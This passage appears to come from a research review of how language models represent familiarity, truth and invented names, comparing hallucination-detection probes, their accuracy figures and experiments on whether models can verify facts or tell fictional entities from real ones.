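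Swapping surnames would also help with subtler traces of how someone invented a name, which comparing ordinary and unusual forms can't detect. Another useful control, which Brzezinka also suggests, would be the names of real things that became known only after a model's training data ended. If Qwen3's probe scored these names like other real names, it would have to be responding to their form, because the model couldn't have been trained on text about the things they name. If it scored them like fabricated names, earlier exposure would be the better explanation. Ferrando and colleagues' test with new songs showed that their latents mostly didn't treat the titles as known, but it didn't include fabricated titles for comparison.

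Existence could still have its own effect on the signal among familiar names, because a model may have read that Winterfell is fictional. The signal would then differ between Manchester and Winterfell but not between Ashwellthorpe and "Ashwickthorpe". But that might only show that the model separates fiction from geography. The Mountains of Kong would help to check this, because they don't exist but don't come from a story either. Nineteenth-century mapmakers drew them across West Africa as a real range.

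## Does a model register that a name it is producing is invented?

A model writes a name in pieces, so the name is not complete until the last piece. The finished name then becomes part of the model's input, just like a name from a user, and could produce a familiarity signal, but too late to keep the name out of the answer. An earlier signal would have to come from the separate pieces or from the model's state before it starts the name.

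The probabilities a model gives to the tokens of a name are a poor sign of whether the name is invented. Suppose a model writes "One of her students was Daniel Harmon" about a professor, and gives "Daniel" a probability of 0.03, "Har" 0.05 and "mon" 0.9. The low probabilities may mean that the model is guessing, or that the professor had dozens of students and it could truthfully have named any of them. High probabilities don't guarantee that a name is real either, since models repeated some invented package names every time.

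### Labelling the details in long answers

Obeso and colleagues tested whether activations give a better warning. They gave models about 24,000 prompts on specialized topics, famous people, research literature and landmark court cases. Each prompt asked for as many specific details as possible, which encourages invention. (Less famous court cases mostly led to refusals, so they left those out.)

The researchers tested how well Claude 4 Sonnet could tell supported details from hallucinated ones in such answers by planting 904 errors in rephrased Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 81% of the errors but also wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. The researchers used labels like these both to train the probes and to score them.

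A labelled detail can be longer than the error in it. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, and a probe shouldn't have to raise the alarm at "born". The training loss therefore has two parts:

$$L = (1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\text{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega\sum_s \text{BCE}\left(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\right)$$

BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the predicted probability $p$ moves away from the label $y$, which is 1 for hallucinated and 0 for supported. The first sum covers every subword token, and the weight $w_i$ is ten times as large for tokens inside a labelled detail. The second sum uses only the highest score within each detail $s$. As $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, the loss comes to depend on that highest score, so it is low for a hallucinated detail if any score is high, and for a supported detail only if every score is low.

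Besides linear probes, they trained *LoRA probes*, which also add small trainable matrices to the model's layers. These usually score higher, but they can learn to compute something the original model didn't represent, so the linear probes are better evidence about the model itself. The table compares both with the best of three baselines: the probability of each subword token, the spread of probabilities over possible next tokens (entropy), and semantic entropy. All numbers are AUROCs.

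| Text | Llama 3.1 8B: best baseline | Linear | LoRA | Llama 3.3 70B: best baseline | Linear | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.894 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Medical answers (HealthBench) | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.896 | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Trivia answers (TriviaQA) | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

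The probes did clearly better in long text, including medical answers to questions they had not been trained on. In short trivia answers, entropy did slightly better than the linear probe on the smaller model. These scores are all inflated, because the researchers kept only questions that a model got right in all five attempts or in none.

Even probes that score well make many errors. The linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B found 65% of the hallucinated details in long answers, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones. At those rates, in a text with 100 hallucinated details and 900 supported ones, it would flag 65 hallucinated details and 90 supported ones, so most of its flags would be wrong.

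The researchers also used probe scores to stop Llama 3.3 70B in the middle of an answer and replace the answer with "I don't know". On a set of hard factual questions, this reduced wrong answers from about 55% of questions to 9%, but it also reduced correct answers from 21% to 10%.

### Invention, uncertainty or error?

The probes seem to detect unsupported details in general, and these results don't show that they detect invention specifically. Claude was instructed to count a detail as correct only if it exists and fits the context, so a real judge in the wrong case is labeled "hallucinated". So is a wrong year, although every year exists. Dates were among the most common details, and the probes did about equally well on dates, people and organizations.

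The mathematics results suggest this too. A solution to an equation contains no named entities, yet the highest probe score anywhere in it helped to predict whether the final answer was wrong. (Part of this could be length, since harder problems tend to have longer solutions, which give the maximum more chances to be high.)

The probes must detect more than uncertainty about the next subword token, because they easily beat entropy in long text. But *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that strong scores from activations don't prove that activations add anything beyond what the outputs provide. Testing that requires a comparison with several output signals combined, and Obeso and colleagues compared their probes with one baseline at a time.

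The probes also work on text that other models wrote. Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe on each of five models and tested it on the other models' answers. The AUROCs were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those for a model's own text. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, found that a second model reading an answer can detect where a hallucination begins at least as well as the model that wrote it, even when the reader is smaller.

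A model reading the text has no access to what the writing model had stored or how confident it was, so much of the signal must come from the text. This fits a familiarity signal well, because many of the same names will be unfamiliar to models trained on similar web text. The writing model may also be using familiarity, by reading each name just after producing it.

### Do more complex probes find more?

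Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear probe with a small neural network and tested both on data from Obeso and colleagues, using Qwen2.5 7B (2024). The AUROC rose from 0.902 to 0.953 for long answers and from 0.834 to 0.922 for trivia, but fell from 0.965 to 0.955 for medical answers. These gains are hard to trust because the reported accuracy matches the AUROC to four digits in all eight cases, although the two measure different things.

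Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that a well-regularized linear probe matched or beat twelve more elaborate designs at detecting false answers, with an AUROC of 0.952. They gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters true and false answers to the same questions and compared the average activations for each kind. The difference between the averages is a single direction. Detection using only this direction gave an AUROC of 0.834, and removing it from the activations reduced detection to chance (0.499).

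The directions from different datasets were roughly perpendicular to each other, so each dataset seems to have its own signal of falsehood rather than sharing a simple, general one. The models also read answers that somebody else had written, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens while a model produces a name. Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to this setting and suggest that more complex probes may help with freely generated text.

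Probes can also fail badly. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested probes on answers that Mistral 7B based on a source text, counting anything the source didn't support as an error. Linear probes reached only 0.54 to 0.57, while features that didn't require activations reached 0.77 to 0.83. A claim can contradict the source and still contain only familiar names, so a probe that mostly detects familiarity should do poorly on this task.

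### Recall or truth?

Cheang and colleagues argue that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is using a stored association, regardless of whether that association gives a true answer. That would explain why their detectors worked much better on errors made without such an association than on errors that came from one, such as saying Obama was born in Chicago.

For Llama 3 8B, their probes separated unassociated errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93. The number of Wikipedia page views for the subject alone gave an AUROC of 0.87. Most of the probes' success could therefore come from detecting that the question is about somebody obscure.

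The errors that probes miss are concentrated among famous subjects. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by popularity:

| Subjects | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least popular | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Most popular | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated errors make up about 1% of errors for the least popular subjects and 29% for the most popular. People presumably ask more often about popular subjects, so a detector may do worse in ordinary use than on a test full of obscure names.

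In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied what truthfulness probes rely on in 12 models. They stopped all later tokens from attending to the question's key words and checked whether the probe's classification of the answer changed. It changed for some answers. For the rest, which more often concerned less popular entities, it usually stayed the same even when the model was given the answer without any question. Luo and colleagues conclude that when a model lacks the stored fact, the answer itself still contains evidence about whether it is true.

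But an answer without its question is often neither true nor false. "Columbia" is correct for the capital of South Carolina and wrong for the capital of Georgia. If a probe classifies an answer the same way without the question, its output must depend on something like the answer's wording or familiarity. Taking the two kinds of answer into account did improve detection for Llama 3 8B on four sets of questions, raising the range of AUROCs from 0.70–0.89 to 0.79–0.94. But Luo and colleagues didn't test associated errors separately, so their results don't directly answer the objection.

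Lee and colleagues provide a stronger reply. Both answers in each of their pairs belong to the same question, so the popularity of its subject can't distinguish them. The activations must therefore contain more than recognition of the subject. The extra information could still be about style, because people or models may have written the true and false answers in such datasets differently. The perpendicular directions suggest that this information isn't one general sense of truth.

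On present evidence, Cheang and colleagues are closer to the truth about short factual answers, but they didn't study long ones. It would help to divide the false details collected by Obeso and colleagues into associated and unassociated errors and score the probes on each, but nobody seems to have done this.

### Can a model reject a fact that it would produce?

A model can sometimes check a fact better than it can produce it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, call this the *generation-verification gap*. They made up 150 facts, such as the cure for a nonexistent disease, and fine-tuned eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten wordings of each. As training went on, they tested whether the models could produce each answer, accept it when offered, and reject a wrong one.

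All the models learned to verify answers before they learned to produce them. When training continued on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the answers much faster than the ability to verify them. After being trained on a new cure in place of the old one, the models named only the new cure when asked, but accepted both as correct.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar progression with stock index values, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For facts that people rarely write about, the models could neither produce nor verify the answer. With more coverage they could verify it, and with the most coverage they could also produce it, though never for lottery numbers.

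For facts in the middle range, a model might write a wrong name and reject it when asked about it afterwards. But a model is most likely to invent names on subjects it has read almost nothing about, and it can't verify names there either. Davidson and colleagues also mostly supplied the wrong answers themselves. A model's own errors should be harder for it to reject, because it gave them a relatively high probability.

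Obeso and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B to judge whether sentences from their own answers contained hallucinations. The AUROCs were 0.81 to 0.89 for trivia and 0.58 to 0.68 for long answers, far below those of the researchers' activation probes. Fine-tuning the models for the task helped only a little. The activations evidently contained information about errors that the models' judgments did not reflect.

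### Familiar but unreal

All of this concerns whether a statement is correct, not whether the thing it describes exists. For example, a model that gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street has correctly recalled a familiar detail about a fictional character.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* tested whether a model treats a name as real by comparing the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" after prompts such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is". Qwen3 14B (2025) gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real and the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, 3%. On average, real entities scored 85 percentage points higher than fictional ones and 87 points higher than made-up ones like tavoxidine. The model can therefore treat a name as both well known and unreal.

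The test is weaker evidence about made-up names. A model that has never encountered tavoxidine has to choose between "real" and "fictional", and may choose "fictional" only because the name is unfamiliar. The real examples include Princess Diana and penicillin, which are as familiar as Harry Potter. The model might also label an obscure real drug "fictional", in which case its apparent belief that tavoxidine is invented would only reflect unfamiliarity.

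Probing activations gave a weaker result. The researchers trained linear probes on true and false statements about other subjects, then applied them to statements that an entity exists. On average, the probes assigned a 76% probability of truth to these statements for real entities and 45% for made-up ones, a gap of about 30 points compared with 87. The gap may be smaller because general truth probes are poor at detecting existence.

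These beliefs are also easy to disturb. The researchers fine-tuned the chat version of Qwen3 14B on invented documents that described unrelated things, including companies that don't exist, as real. Afterwards, the model gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, although none of the documents were about him, and the gap between real and made-up entities shrank from 87 points to 31. The model's familiarity with Harry Potter presumably didn't change much, which is another reason to measure familiarity and reality separately.

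### What would count as a signal of invention?

A useful signal would have to appear before the model finishes the name. The scores of Obeso and colleagues don't show when that happens, because each detail receives its highest score from any of its pieces, possibly the last. Gupta and Buscaldi looked for the first subword token of each hallucinated passage. In text from the small model SmolLM2 1.7B (2024), a simple probe detected these first tokens with an AUROC of 0.90. They were only 2.4% of the text, though, and the probe found 39% of them, with about two false alarms for every correct one. It may also have learned where new claims tend to start, true or false. (Some of their more complex detectors read the text in both directions, so they would be no use as an early warning.)

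A model can carry information about a name before it produces any part of it. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, gave three small models descriptions of 200 everyday objects, each followed by "This object is called". In the middle layers, the activations at "called" resembled those for the right name more than those for other names. Copying the activations of the whole description into a neutral prompt made the name more likely, but copying only those at "called", halfway through the network, had a weak effect. A third method of reading the name stayed near chance. All the objects have real names, so the study can't show whether the activations differ when a model is about to invent one. A model might prepare an invented name, such as "Roman Lewandowicz", in the same way.

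The signal would also have to be absent when the model writes an obscure real name. The existing probes learned almost the opposite, because Obeso and colleagues labeled details as hallucinated when Claude couldn't verify them. Software packages would make a better test, because researchers could compare invented names with the names of real but rarely used packages, matched for length and for the probability of their pieces.

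Finally, the model itself would have to use the signal. When a probe's score stops an answer, only the researchers are using it. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, went further with Gemma 3 12B (2025). Probes marked suspicious claims, the model chose whether to keep, retract or correct each one, and other probes rewarded good choices during training. The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the model inventing less, while 35 came from inserting its corrections into the text as it wrote and 13 from the corrections themselves. The corrections all depended on the outside monitor.

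Training a LoRA probe can change a model's behaviour more directly. Obeso and colleagues show an answer about collagen and arthritis in which the adapted Llama 3.1 8B cited a 2019 study, then wrote in the reference list that it couldn't find the study. This is one of a few chosen examples, and the training had altered the model. To test whether an unmodified model uses such a signal, researchers could raise or lower the signal within its natural range while the model writes a name, and see whether the model breaks off or chooses a different name. Che and Li did this for names in questions, but nobody seems to have published the same test for names that a model produces.
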